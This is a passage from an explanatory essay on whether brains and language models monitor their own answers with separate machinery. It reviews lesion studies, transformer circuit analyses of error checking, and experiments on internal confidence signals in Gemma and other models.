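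Nelson and Dunlosky's explanation is that just after study, short-term memory still holds a copy of what the student saw. The second word of almost every pair therefore comes back easily, so ease is a poor guide to which words will last. After half a minute of other pairs, a student who can still produce "tree" must be getting it from long-term memory, which she will have to rely on in the test. Consistent with this, the delay helps only if the prompt is "ocean" alone. If the experimenter shows both words, she doesn't have to retrieve "tree" and so doesn't learn whether she could.

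*When Predictions Create Reality*, a 1992 reply, points out that delayed judgments also give people a chance to practise. A student who sees "ocean" and silently recalls "tree" strengthens her memory of "tree", so her prediction that she will remember it comes true partly because she made it. A student who cannot recall the word gets no benefit. Nelson and Dunlosky's participants did report practising like this. In the 1994 experiment, recall was about seven percentage points higher after delayed judgments, which would fit this explanation, although Dunlosky and Nelson note that two earlier experiments had not shown the difference.

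One test only partly supports the short-term explanation. *Enhanced metamemory at delays* (1997) reports that distracting people for between 2.5 and 30 seconds right after they studied an item made their judgments more accurate, as it should if distraction clears short-term memory. But judgments made after four or five minutes were more accurate still, so something besides the short-term copy must matter. *Judgments of Learning at Delays* also reports that more than half of people's delayed ratings were at the two ends of the scale, whereas their immediate ratings were usually in the middle. People might rate this way after a delay if they had just tried to recall the word and either got it or didn't.

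In each of these explanations, the student learns about her memory by using it. The retrieval that informs her judgment is the same kind she will need in the test. Informing her judgment is a separate role for retrieval, and retrieval gives a better signal once the short-term copy is gone, but neither requires a separate part. Still, something has to turn the outcome of the attempt into a rating and a decision to keep studying. Behavioural experiments alone can't show whether this step uses the same brain tissue as retrieval.

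### Disabling part of the brain

If a particular brain region forms confidence judgments, damage to it should make confidence a worse guide to accuracy without affecting accuracy itself. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues tested this in 2014 with one visual task and one memory task. They compared seven patients with lesions in the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to eleven patients with temporal lobe lesions and nineteen healthy people.

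All three groups performed about equally well. In the visual task, though, the confidence ratings of the patients with prefrontal lesions distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than other people's did. Their confidence was normal in the memory task, which shows that they could still understand and use a confidence scale. It also suggests that the damaged region isn't a monitor for everything the brain does. However, seven patients are a small group, and natural lesions seldom match the boundaries a researcher would choose.

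Drugs allow more control, since the experimenter can choose which brain area to silence and compare each animal with and without the drug. Miyamoto and colleagues (2017) trained macaques to indicate whether they had seen a picture before and then to bet on their answer. In brain scans, one area of the frontal lobe had been active when the monkeys judged their memories of items seen longer ago, and another when they judged memories of recent ones. When the researchers temporarily silenced the first area, the monkeys' bets on older items matched the accuracy of their answers less well. Silencing the second area had the same effect on bets on recent items. In both cases, the monkeys recognised pictures as well as before.

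Rats can't rate their confidence on a scale, but researchers can infer it from how long they wait for a reward. In an experiment by Lak and colleagues (2014), a rat smelled a mixture of two odours, chose one of two ports according to which odour was stronger, and then had to wait an unpredictable time for its reward. A wrong choice earned nothing. Rats normally wait longer after choices that are more likely to be correct. After the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, was silenced, the rats chose no less accurately, but how long they waited no longer depended on how likely they were to be correct.

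The drug might have left the rats' confidence intact but disrupted its effect on how long they waited. To decide how long to wait, an animal must weigh its confidence against the value of its time, and the orbitofrontal cortex is known to matter for judgments of value. A 2019 study by Kwok, Cai and Buckley gives this reading some support. It found that lesions of the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impaired macaques' ability to judge their own memories, but lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex did not. The tasks and species differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

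Milder interventions in healthy people have given less consistent results. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disturb the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, and reported that people's judgments of how clearly they had seen a shape became a poorer guide to their accuracy. Bor and colleagues tried to reproduce this and in 2017 reported no such impairment. Magnetic stimulation is weaker and less predictable than a lesion or a drug, so the failed replication counts against the 2010 result more than against the studies of patients and animals.

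### What a dissociation leaves open

Taken at face value, the studies of lesions and drugs favour separate parts. For at least some tasks, confidence depends on brain tissue that the task itself doesn't need. But this doesn't show that the tissue makes its own assessment of the evidence. If a mechanic cuts the wire to a car's fuel gauge, the car still runs and the gauge stops being informative, even though the gauge only displayed a level measured in the tank. The disabled brain region could likewise be passing on, storing or reporting information that arises elsewhere.

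A well-known model of error detection shows how little a monitor of this kind might do. When people press a wrong key in a fast task, their brains produce a characteristic electrical signal within about a tenth of a second. The signal seems to come from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) argued that the brain doesn't need to compare the response it made with the one it should have made to produce this signal. Another explanation was that it does make this comparison, which raises the question of why the brain didn't make the correct response in the first place if it already had it available.

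In their model, a person has to press one key if the middle letter of a row is H and another if it is S. The row HHSHH calls for the S key, but the surrounding letters push towards the H key. Each response has a level of activation, and conflict is high when both are active at once:

conflict = activation of H × activation of S × strength of the inhibition between them.

Suppose that the last factor is 1, and that she wrongly presses H when its activation is 0.8 and S's is 0.1. The conflict is 0.08. Her visual system keeps processing the row, and the middle letter gains influence. A moment later, S has risen to 0.5 and H has fallen only to 0.6, so the conflict is 0.30. After a correct press, further processing strengthens the response she has already made and weakens the other. If S goes from 0.8 to 0.9 and H from 0.1 to 0.05, conflict falls from 0.08 to 0.045. A surge of conflict just after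 a response is therefore a sign of an error.

In this model, the evidence that exposes an error comes from the same processing that caused it, continuing a little longer, as in the post-decisional model of the moving dots. No part of the model inspects the answer or has information about which key was right. The only addition is a component that registers, as a single number, how strongly two responses compete. By Nelson and Narens's standard, this component is hardly an inner supervisor, because a single number is a very limited model of the process it measures. Yet if a surgeon removed it, the person would press the keys as accurately as before on each trial but lose a signal of her mistakes, and anyone who saw only those results might conclude that the surgeon had removed a supervisor.

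Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) used a pair of neural networks like the one in Dehaene's reply to Comte, but their second network placed high or low wagers on the first one's answers and learned from experience when a high wager would win. They used the pair to simulate people who perform better than chance but wager poorly, including a patient with blindsight. The simulations show that good performance and poor confidence can result from two linked networks. They can't show that a brain with the same pattern is built that way, because the researchers designed the networks to be separate.

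The second network's wagers also could not feed back into the first network. The second network was a separate monitor with its own states, but it was what Nelson and Narens call spylike, because it could not change the work it was judging. The animals' confidence, however, did affect how they bet and how long they waited. Betting and waiting don't test whether the silenced regions also affect how an animal searches its memory or looks again at a stimulus.

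Damage with the opposite effect, worsening performance but leaving confidence as good a guide as before, would be stronger evidence for separate parts. This is hard to establish because a patient who has lost most of her memory gives the monitor less to distinguish, so her confidence may become less informative even if the monitor is intact. Researchers have to adjust for performance, for example by comparing meta-d′ with d′, and such adjustments are least reliable when performance is close to chance. The two areas in Miyamoto's macaques do show opposite effects, but the contrast is between judging older memories and judging recent ones. This separates the two monitors from each other, but the evidence that each is separate from the memory it judges is still the finding that recognition survived.

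## Do transformers check with different machinery from the one they compute with?

Researchers can study transformers with finer tools than lesions and drugs. They can switch off a single attention head, run the same text again and compare the two outputs exactly. They can also copy activity from one run into another. If a transformer uses different components to add numbers and to check the sums, these experiments should reveal it.

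### Finding a circuit in one sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that detect mistakes in four small language models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. They gave the models short word problems with worked solutions. In one problem of this kind, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. The solution states that 5 + 8 = 16, and then that Jane has 13 apples. The text ends with "The above reasoning is", and a model that detects the mistake should continue with a word like "invalid". A second version has 13 in both places, so the model should continue with "valid".

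Activation patching takes three runs:

1. The researchers run the model on the faulty text and store a component's activity.
2. They run it on the sound text, where it answers "valid".
3. They run it on the sound text again, but replace the component's activity with what they stored from the faulty text.

If the third run moves towards "invalid", the component carries information about the mistake and the verdict depends on it. The size of the move is a change in

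D = score of "invalid" − score of "valid".

Suppose D is 4 on the faulty text and −4 on the sound one, and patching one head raises D from −4 to −2. That head then accounts for a quarter of the difference.

Patching everything in turn is slow because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a full sweep needs a separate run for every component. Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to test the connections between components, and even their smallest models have 84,715 of these at each token position. They therefore estimated the effect of each patch:

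change in D ≈ (z on the faulty text − z on the sound text) × ∂D/∂z.

Here z is the activity passing along a connection, and ∂D/∂z is how steeply D changes with z on the sound text. The estimate assumes that D changes linearly with z, so it can be wrong where D doesn't. The researchers ranked the connections by the size of the estimate, then added them from the top until those connections alone reproduced the full model's difference in scores to within 1%. This took between 100 and 900 connections. A subset that can produce a behaviour by itself is called a circuit.

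### Checking whether the numbers match

The circuits looked similar in all four models. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number, and a smaller group in the upper layers led to the output. The middle layers contained several heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. All the numbers in these solutions lie between 10 and 19, so only their second digits can differ. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of these heads linked the second digits of the two numbers strongly when they were the same and weakly when they were different, whether or not the sum was right.

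A checker like this should miss an error that appears twice. "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples" is wrong, but the numbers match. The researchers tested this and found a steep drop in accuracy:

| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
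| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

A model scored only if it rejected the faulty version and accepted the sound one, so a model that always answered "valid" would get zero. Qwen-2.5-Math was almost perfect on single errors and close to zero on repeated ones.

To see whether the consistency heads were responsible, the researchers ran the models on texts with a repeated error and gave these heads the attention patterns they have when the numbers differ. Changing six heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B raised its accuracy considerably, and the other models improved too. But the researchers also multiplied the substituted patterns by more than three, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict without showing how much they contribute at normal strength.

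### The right answer in the wrong place

When a sum stopped at the equals sign, as in "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the correct result every time. The circuits for this lay mostly in the higher layers. Likewise, probes of Qwen-2.5-1.5B could read the correct result only in the higher layers. The middle layers therefore compare the written numbers before the network has finished computing the correct result.

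Later positions cannot easily make up for this, because the upper layers' results reach the lower layers only through the next token, which the researchers had already set to a wrong digit.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then added the missing connection by hand. They took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activity in layer 22 at the first digit of the result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the network predicts the second, so its upper layers should contain the correct second digit, which is 3 in Jane's case. The patch in effect put this 3 beside the 6 in the text. The researchers report that accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%, presumably meaning percentage points, which would raise it from 12.4% to about 93%. Accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. Similar patches brought large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini, but a more modest one in Llama.

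Suppose Ann correctly adds up a restaurant bill in her head while Ben, in another room, compares the total printed on the bill with the amount on the card slip. If both show the same wrong figure, Ben approves it, because Ann's total never reaches him. The models' adding and checking parts were separate in much the same sense, and their checking improved when the researchers connected the two. By Nelson and Narens's standard, the original arrangement hardly counts as monitoring the addition, since no information flowed from the addition to the check.

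If this explanation is right, a model that computes the result earlier should do better. Phi-3-Mini fits, because its middle layers carried some information about the correct result and it did best on repeated errors. Qwen-2.5-Math fits less well, because Bertolazzi and colleagues also mention moderate probe accuracy in its middle layers, but it did worst.

The experiment also differs from a model checking its own work, because the problems were single-digit additions and the researchers planted errors that none of the models would have made. When a model gets a harder sum wrong on its own, its upper layers may well contain the wrong result, and sending that result to the lower layers would only confirm the mistake.

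Finding two circuits at different depths also doesn't establish a full dissociation, because the researchers don't report disabling the consistency heads and then testing addition, or the reverse. A head in one circuit may also have other functions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many heads in Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen models take part in more than one subtask of a deduction. The four small models seem to check and compute mainly in different places, but this doesn't show that they have parts reserved for checking.

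### Three heads that end a search

A model trained to reason has to judge its own attempts. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe to train a model with three billion weights on a number puzzle called CountDown. In one example, the model has to combine 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. It learned to try combinations one at a time and label each "(this works)" or "(not 28)". It stops when it labels one as working, so its verdict determines whether it keeps trying.

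When an attempt was correct, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the question. The researchers ranked these heads by how strongly each activates units in later layers that make words like "success" more likely. Switching off three of them, all in layer 17, made the model reject correct solutions and continue searching indefinitely in nearly all of 300 test cases.

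Like the consistency heads, these heads seem to compare one written number with another. This is a good test in CountDown, where the target is correct by definition, but it doesn't catch every error. If the target were 28 and the model wrote "40 − 14 + 20 = 28", the comparison would presumably approve it, even though the correct result is 46.

Lee and colleagues switched the heads off only when the model was about to give a verdict. The experiment therefore shows that the verdict depends on these heads, but not whether the model could do the arithmetic without them. This makes it only partial evidence that checking and computing use separate parts.

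The same study gives better evidence for a separate state. The researchers trained a probe on the network's activity just after an attempt, when the next token is an opening bracket whether or not the attempt has succeeded. In most layers, the probe distinguished successes from failures more than 90% of the time. Adding the probe's direction to the network's activity could make the model declare success after a failed attempt, or failure after a successful one, without changing the attempt itself, as the separate-state reading predicts. However, the researchers only give examples of this and don't report how often the intervention works.

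The base model, before any reinforcement learning, could also solve the puzzle in this format when given five worked examples. Disabling the larger group of heads spoiled its checking too, but disabling the three heads had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

The result was less clear in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights. With 351 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it would reject a correct solution but usually then correct itself, writing, for example, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The researchers take this as a hint of a larger circuit for checking. But if they disabled the heads only at the verdict, as they did in the smaller model, the heads were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait", and the recovery could come from those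 same heads rechecking the solution.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports causal tests on a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, but they examine an internal confidence signal rather than whether checking has its own components. Results from three-billion-parameter models are weak evidence about models many times that size.

### What a researcher can read and what the network uses

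A network might contain plenty of information about its errors without using any of it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for such information in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the small network in each layer with a transcoder, which is trained to imitate that network using a limited number of features that people can often interpret. For each step of a reasoning trace, they graphed which features influenced which others and summarised the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. A classifier outside the model learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

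One measure of such a classifier is how often it rates a wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one. Guessing would give 50%. On multi-step arithmetic the classifier scored 92%, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. On school-level word problems the figures were 70% and 63%. The classifier would be a poor alarm in practice, because catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean also flagging 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems. What it learned was also specific to the task, since a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on word problems.

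Still, the computation clearly contains some trace of its own errors, though this doesn't make Llama its own monitor. Zhao and colleagues use separate software to calculate their statistics from a whole graph after the step, and nothing in their results indicates that any component of Llama collects similar information. The classifier is spylike in Nelson and Narens's sense, because it has no influence over the computation.

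The researchers then intervened in the model's computation themselves. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and arrived at 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced the error to a single feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplying. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that the features helped cause the errors. But the feature they switched off was part of the faulty calculation, not a sign of doubt about it, and the classifier that did the monitoring was outside the network.

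A trained probe can sometimes extract even more information from a model's activity. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes trained on Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 that could recover both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer. In the deeper layers, detectors built on the same activity predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. A network may therefore contain evidence against an answer and still give that answer, although the probe can do some of the processing needed to extract that evidence.

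To find out whether the network uses such information, researchers have to alter that information and see whether the output changes. *COMPASS* (2026) tested individual heads this way and found that many encoded whether an attempt was correct, but altering their activity affected the model's answer for only a few. Most of the heads from which a probe can decode correctness may therefore play no part in monitoring. The three heads in the CountDown model pass this test, since disabling them changed what the model did next.

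### Repair without an evident checker

A network can also be trained to correct errors without a built-in checker. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, used a recurrent transformer, which sends its results back through the same block of layers many times. This gives the upper layers a regular route to the lower ones, similar to the one Bertolazzi's group had to create by hand.

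The task is a web of small calculations, in which every result is the remainder after division by 23. For instance:

x = 20 + 2 = 22

y = 2 + 6 = 8

z = x × y = 176, which leaves a remainder of 15.

On each pass, the block works out the values that depend on results it already has. The researchers converted the outcome into discrete symbols before the next pass so that small inaccuracies wouldn't build up. During training, they occasionally replaced some of these values at random, for example changing x from 22 to 5. They penalised the network for every wrong value it should have been able to work out by that pass, so it had to learn to change x back to 22.

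The recurrent network trained on problems with at most 32 values, and with all the researchers' methods combined, it solved problems with up to 128 almost perfectly. Ordinary transformers that wrote out their working had trouble with problems much beyond 40 values. The recurrent network made occasional errors but could correct them on the next pass.

This looks like self-monitoring in which the checking is separate only in its role, since the same weights compute and repair. But the network might just work out x again from 20 and 2 on every pass and overwrite whatever was there. That would remove errors without detecting them, as a student would if she redid every sum without looking at her earlier answers.

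Altabaa and colleagues found that error correction needed more layers in the block. They suggest that the network must identify and correct earlier errors before it can carry out the current step. But recalculating everything would also need extra layers. If x has changed to 5 and the block goes straight on to z, it gets 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 17 instead of 15. The block has to restore x before using it, whether or not anything in the network detects that x was wrong.

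The researchers looked inside a two-layer network, apparently one trained without the random changes. Its first layer copied the names of the variables in an equation, its second layer looked up their values, and a final stage added them. None of this requires comparing an old result with a new one. To learn whether the self-correcting version contains a checker, researchers would have to look for activity that differs between damaged and intact values, then see whether the repair still works when that activity is removed.

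## Does a language model carry a second signal about its own answers?

If a network checks an answer using only the information that went into it, the check has the same limit as Ben's check with Ann's copied prices, whichever components the network uses for checking.

The models of the moving dots apply fairly directly to language models. The probabilities a language model gives to the possible next tokens take the place of the reading x. Suppose a question has four numbered options, the network gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). If the network's confidence only reads out these probabilities, its confidence in the answer is 0.50, and no other option can rate higher than the first. A second-order network would evaluate the finished answer with a partly independent signal, and could then rate the second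 option higher.

Longer answers loosen the bound, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is "New" with a probability of 0.4 or "Boston" with a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "New", and then "York" with a probability of 0.5. The full answer "New York" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, less than Boston's 0.3. A network that could compare whole answers would have grounds to prefer "Boston" without any new evidence.

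A second signal could arise once the answer is in the text, because the model's computation at later positions can use the question and the answer together to assess how well they fit. Dharshan Kumaran and his colleagues at Google DeepMind look for such a signal in four papers. The results share one group's methods and assumptions, and most of the group's analysis of model internals uses Google's own Gemma models.

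### A judgment formed at a line break

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer network, which answered 77.4% of them correctly. In a new prompt, they showed the model each question with its answer and asked it to rate, without any reasoning, how likely the answer was to be correct, using ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its ratings ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

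The network has to produce its confidence rating at the colon that ends this prompt. The line break just after the answer comes before the request for a rating. Attention does not extend to later text, so the network's processing at the line break can draw on the question and the answer but not on the request. Researchers should therefore find confidence to manipulate at the line break if the network evaluates the answer as soon as it has processed it, but not if it computes confidence only in response to the request.

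The researchers tested this first by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream. They took 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and computed

v = average activity for the high ratings − average activity for the low ratings.

All 50 answers were correct, so v cannot simply be the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding a small multiple of v at the line break raised the later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 at the line break and at layers 30 to 35 at the colon, as expected if the judgment forms at the line break and reaches the colon later. Steering at the position right after the line break had no effect.

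Next, they removed the answer by replacing the vectors that represent its tokens with averages from other questions. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, but doing the same at the next position recovered none. In a third experiment, they left the answer intact and replaced the activity at the line break with an average over confident and doubtful answers, which partly disrupted the ratings.

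The line break might still hold only a copy of the answer, which the model then rates at the colon. So the researchers swapped line-break activity between questions, leaving the text of each question and answer unchanged. Giving a highly rated answer the activity from a low-rated one lowered its rating, and the reverse swap raised it. These changes were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings, and they peaked at layer 26.

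Finally, the researchers blocked attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings. Blocking it from the colon to the question or the answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers. The information therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

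The line break is one channel among several. In the longer prompt, blocking every later position from reading the answer's last token changed half of the ratings. When the line break could still read that token, only 20% changed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call this pathway dominant but not the only one. They found signs of it in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers. In Magistral, however, replacing the activity at the line break with an average had no effect, apparently because information about confidence had already spread through the reasoning trace.

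They also describe the judgment as automatic, meaning it forms before anyone asks for it. But the prompt begins by presenting an answer the model gave earlier, which might itself invite a judgment. Still, these experiments meet the test for a separate state, because changing an internal sign of confidence changed the rating but not the answer.

### More than the token probabilities

Whether this state also carries a separate signal depends on where its information comes from. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with the probabilities the network had given to the tokens of its answer. They worked with logarithms of the probabilities and summarised them in six ways: the mean, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then asked how much of the variation in ratings these numbers could explain, and how much more they could explain with the activity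 at the line break:

gain = share explained by both − share explained by token probabilities alone.

Together, the six summaries of the answer's probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the network's stated confidence. At the best layer, the line-break activity added 38 percentage points. The stated confidence therefore does not simply reflect the probabilities that produced the answer, and the researchers take this as support for a second-order account.

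They add an argument from the position just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, restoring or averaging the activity there had no effect on the ratings. If the ratings were read directly from this activity, which helped to produce the answer, they should have changed.

This rules out a direct readout but not a recalculation. By the time the model rates its answer, the answer is fixed in the text, and at the line break the network can draw on its stored knowledge again through the same weights. Like Ann's second pass through her copied column, this recalculation can repeat an old error, so it is not necessarily an independent check.

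The 38 points also concern the model's stated confidence, not whether its answers are right. If a network trusted any answer containing a famous name, token probabilities could not predict its stated confidence, but that confidence would not help find errors. On these trivia questions, the mean log-probability ranked right answers above wrong ones 75% of the time, slightly better than the model's own ratings. To find a signal that could catch errors, researchers need to examine how the network treats its wrong answers.

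### Rejecting and replacing an answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tests Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The model first answered each question and rated its confidence. It was then shown its answer and replied "Y" or "N" to whether it was correct. Finally, it was shown both its answer and its verdict and answered the question again. It replied "N" to about 31% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones.

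Rejections alone are weak evidence for a second signal, because on an open question a first-order network can also rate its best answer as probably wrong. The researchers derived three more specific predictions from the second-order account:

- Stated confidence should predict the verdict better than token probabilities can.
- Activity at the line break should predict the verdict better than stated confidence can, because a rating reports only part of the internal judgment.
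- The same activity should predict which wrong answers the model can put right.

On the first, the mean log-probability ranked approved answers above rejected ones 67% of the time, and adding stated confidence raised this to 83%. Among wrong answers, the log-probability was no better than guessing (48%), while stated confidence alone reached 74%. In a replication with Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the log-probability predicted the verdict slightly better than stated confidence did over all answers (75% against 70%), and stated confidence was better only among the wrong ones.

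For the other two predictions, the researchers trained probes on layer 30 activity at the line break. They compared the probes' predictions with the best prediction from outward measures, such as token probabilities and stated confidence.

| What the probe had to predict | Outward measures | Line-break activity |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 91% | 99% |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 72% | 96% |
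| Whether a changed wrong answer became right | 48% | 61% |

The model's verdict is almost fully determined before it processes the instruction to verify. But in the first two rows, the probe predicts only that verdict, which would be just as predictable if it came from a strong bias towards some answers. The probe predicts whether the answer is correct only in the last row, where 61% is a modest result.

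Even that row may reflect the model's knowledge of the topic more than an evaluation of the answer. A model that knows a lot about rivers is more likely to recover from a wrong answer about a river. To control for this, the researchers had the model answer each question 20 times with some randomness and used the share of right answers as a measure of what it knew. The line-break activity still improved the prediction of whether the second answer would be right. But this control appears to cover all the questions, not just the 856 wrong answers that the model changed.

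The researchers also report that the probe for the verdict and a probe for this measure of knowledge are nearly perpendicular, and conclude that the two signals are independent. Perpendicular probes in a space of 5,376 dimensions can still give correlated results, so the angle is weak evidence of independence.

The second answers improved accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Because the program used greedy decoding, the gain did not come from random sampling. The researchers attribute it to an evaluation that shifts the network's preference towards another answer. A simpler possibility is that the gain came from the extra computation that longer answers allow, which would not require a second signal. The researchers had told the model to give its first answer without reasoning, but its second answers were typically longer and often contained reasoning.

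The causal experiments give better evidence of where the judgment is located. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, the model could hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the activity at the line break in layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89. Yet replacing only the line break's activity with an average had no effect, because the last token of the answer holds much of the same information. At layer 27, replacing that token's activity with an average left d′ at 0.82, and doing so at both positions left it at 0.31. The restored activity may have included the content of the answer as well as a judgment of it, and the researchers did not repeat the swaps for verdicts.

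The method also worked on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but only when the researchers trained new probes for it. A probe for correctable errors trained on trivia did little better than guessing on the sentence task, and one trained on the sentence task did no better on trivia. A probe for the verdict transferred well from the sentence task to trivia (93%) but poorly the other way (59%). Gemma may judge its answers in both tasks, but it does not seem to represent the result in the same way.

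### From confidence to action

Nelson and Narens's framework also requires control, so a judgment that the network never used would not satisfy it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied a choice much like that of the student who leaves an exam answer blank. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the probability of each model's chosen option. They used other questions to calibrate these probabilities to match actual accuracy as closely as possible. They then repeated the original questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

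GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence in the first round, when it could not decline, predicted which questions it would skip. Each 0.1 rise in confidence lowered the probability of declining by about 12 percentage points. The question's difficulty, its wording and the availability of outside information had much smaller effects.

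In another round, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold T, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as T rose. Ignoring a small effect of difficulty, its behaviour fitted a rule in which it was equally likely to answer or decline when

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At a confidence of 80%, this gives 144 − 97.6, or about 46%. A well-calibrated model that followed the instruction would switch at 80%, so GPT-4o was far too cautious. Even so, it combined its confidence with an instruction. Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it decline most often at the highest threshold.

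To test for causation, they steered Gemma while it chose between answering and declining. It declined 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This result is less decisive than it looks, because they built the steering vector from trials that differed in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. Steering along that vector would probably change how often Gemma declined even if the vector represented a readiness to pick option 5 rather than confidence in an answer.

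Their statistical analysis has the same weakness. It attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to answering. But under greedy decoding, the model declines whenever option 5 has the highest probability, so measuring that shift is close to measuring the outcome itself.

A later experiment avoids most of this difficulty. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, derived a direction from Gemma 4 31B's activity just after it answered, by comparing answers it rated highly with answers it rated low. The model had not yet been told it could decline to answer. He removed the part this direction shared with a similar one for token probabilities, then added the rest to the model's activity while it was deciding whether to commit to an answer. Steering towards low confidence made the model decline more often. Steering towards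 high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely declined to begin with. Something connected with the model's ratings, and not reducible to token probabilities, can therefore influence what it does.

### Confidence that it is right, or readiness to commit

The same paper casts doubt on what that something is. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a second round, it decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran tested how well the first-round confidence predicted this decision and whether the answer was correct. In four models that did not reason before answering, stated confidence usually predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 13 percentage points. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

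That gap alone would not prove much, because it could appear even if a model's confidence were only a noisy estimate of whether it was right. If the model declined to answer whenever that estimate fell below 0.6, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly but its correctness only roughly.

Kumaran therefore used a straight-line fit to remove from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could predict, then tested whether the remainder predicted correctness. It should do so if it were further evidence about the answer, but not if it were noise. He also removed from the token probabilities what stated confidence could predict, and ran the same test. The medians across the four models and two sets of questions were as follows.

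| What remained | Predicts the decision | Predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without token probabilities | 64% | 49% |
| Token probabilities without stated confidence | 63% | 69% |

When guessing is right 50% of the time, the part of a model's stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain helps predict whether the model will stand by its answer, but not whether the answer is right. Similarly, a bold student might hand in more of her guesses, and her boldness would predict what she hands in without improving her score.

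The 38 points of variation in the model's ratings, and the verdicts behind the strongest figures for error detection, may therefore largely reflect readiness to commit, like the decision to show an answer. But a second signal in Fleming and Daw's sense has to carry information about whether the answer is correct.

Activity inside Gemma 4 fits this reading. A probe of this activity just after the answer predicted the later decision 94% of the time, considerably better than a combination of the model's ratings and its token probabilities. It predicted whether the answer was correct only 66% of the time, about as well as the same combination, so it found no hidden knowledge of the model's errors.

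Timing also complicates the second-order account. In the multiple-choice study with the option to decline, Kumaran and colleagues predicted both kinds of confidence from Gemma 3's activity just before it answered. The activity explained 58% of the variation in the adjusted probabilities and 39% of the variation in the ratings the model gave later. The model therefore seems to form at least some of the judgment before it answers. The same position mattered little for the trivia ratings, perhaps because those questions didn't show the model the possible answers in advance, as multiple-choice questions do. The researchers say their findings are consistent with a second-order account but do not establish one on their own.

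### How good a summary are token probabilities?

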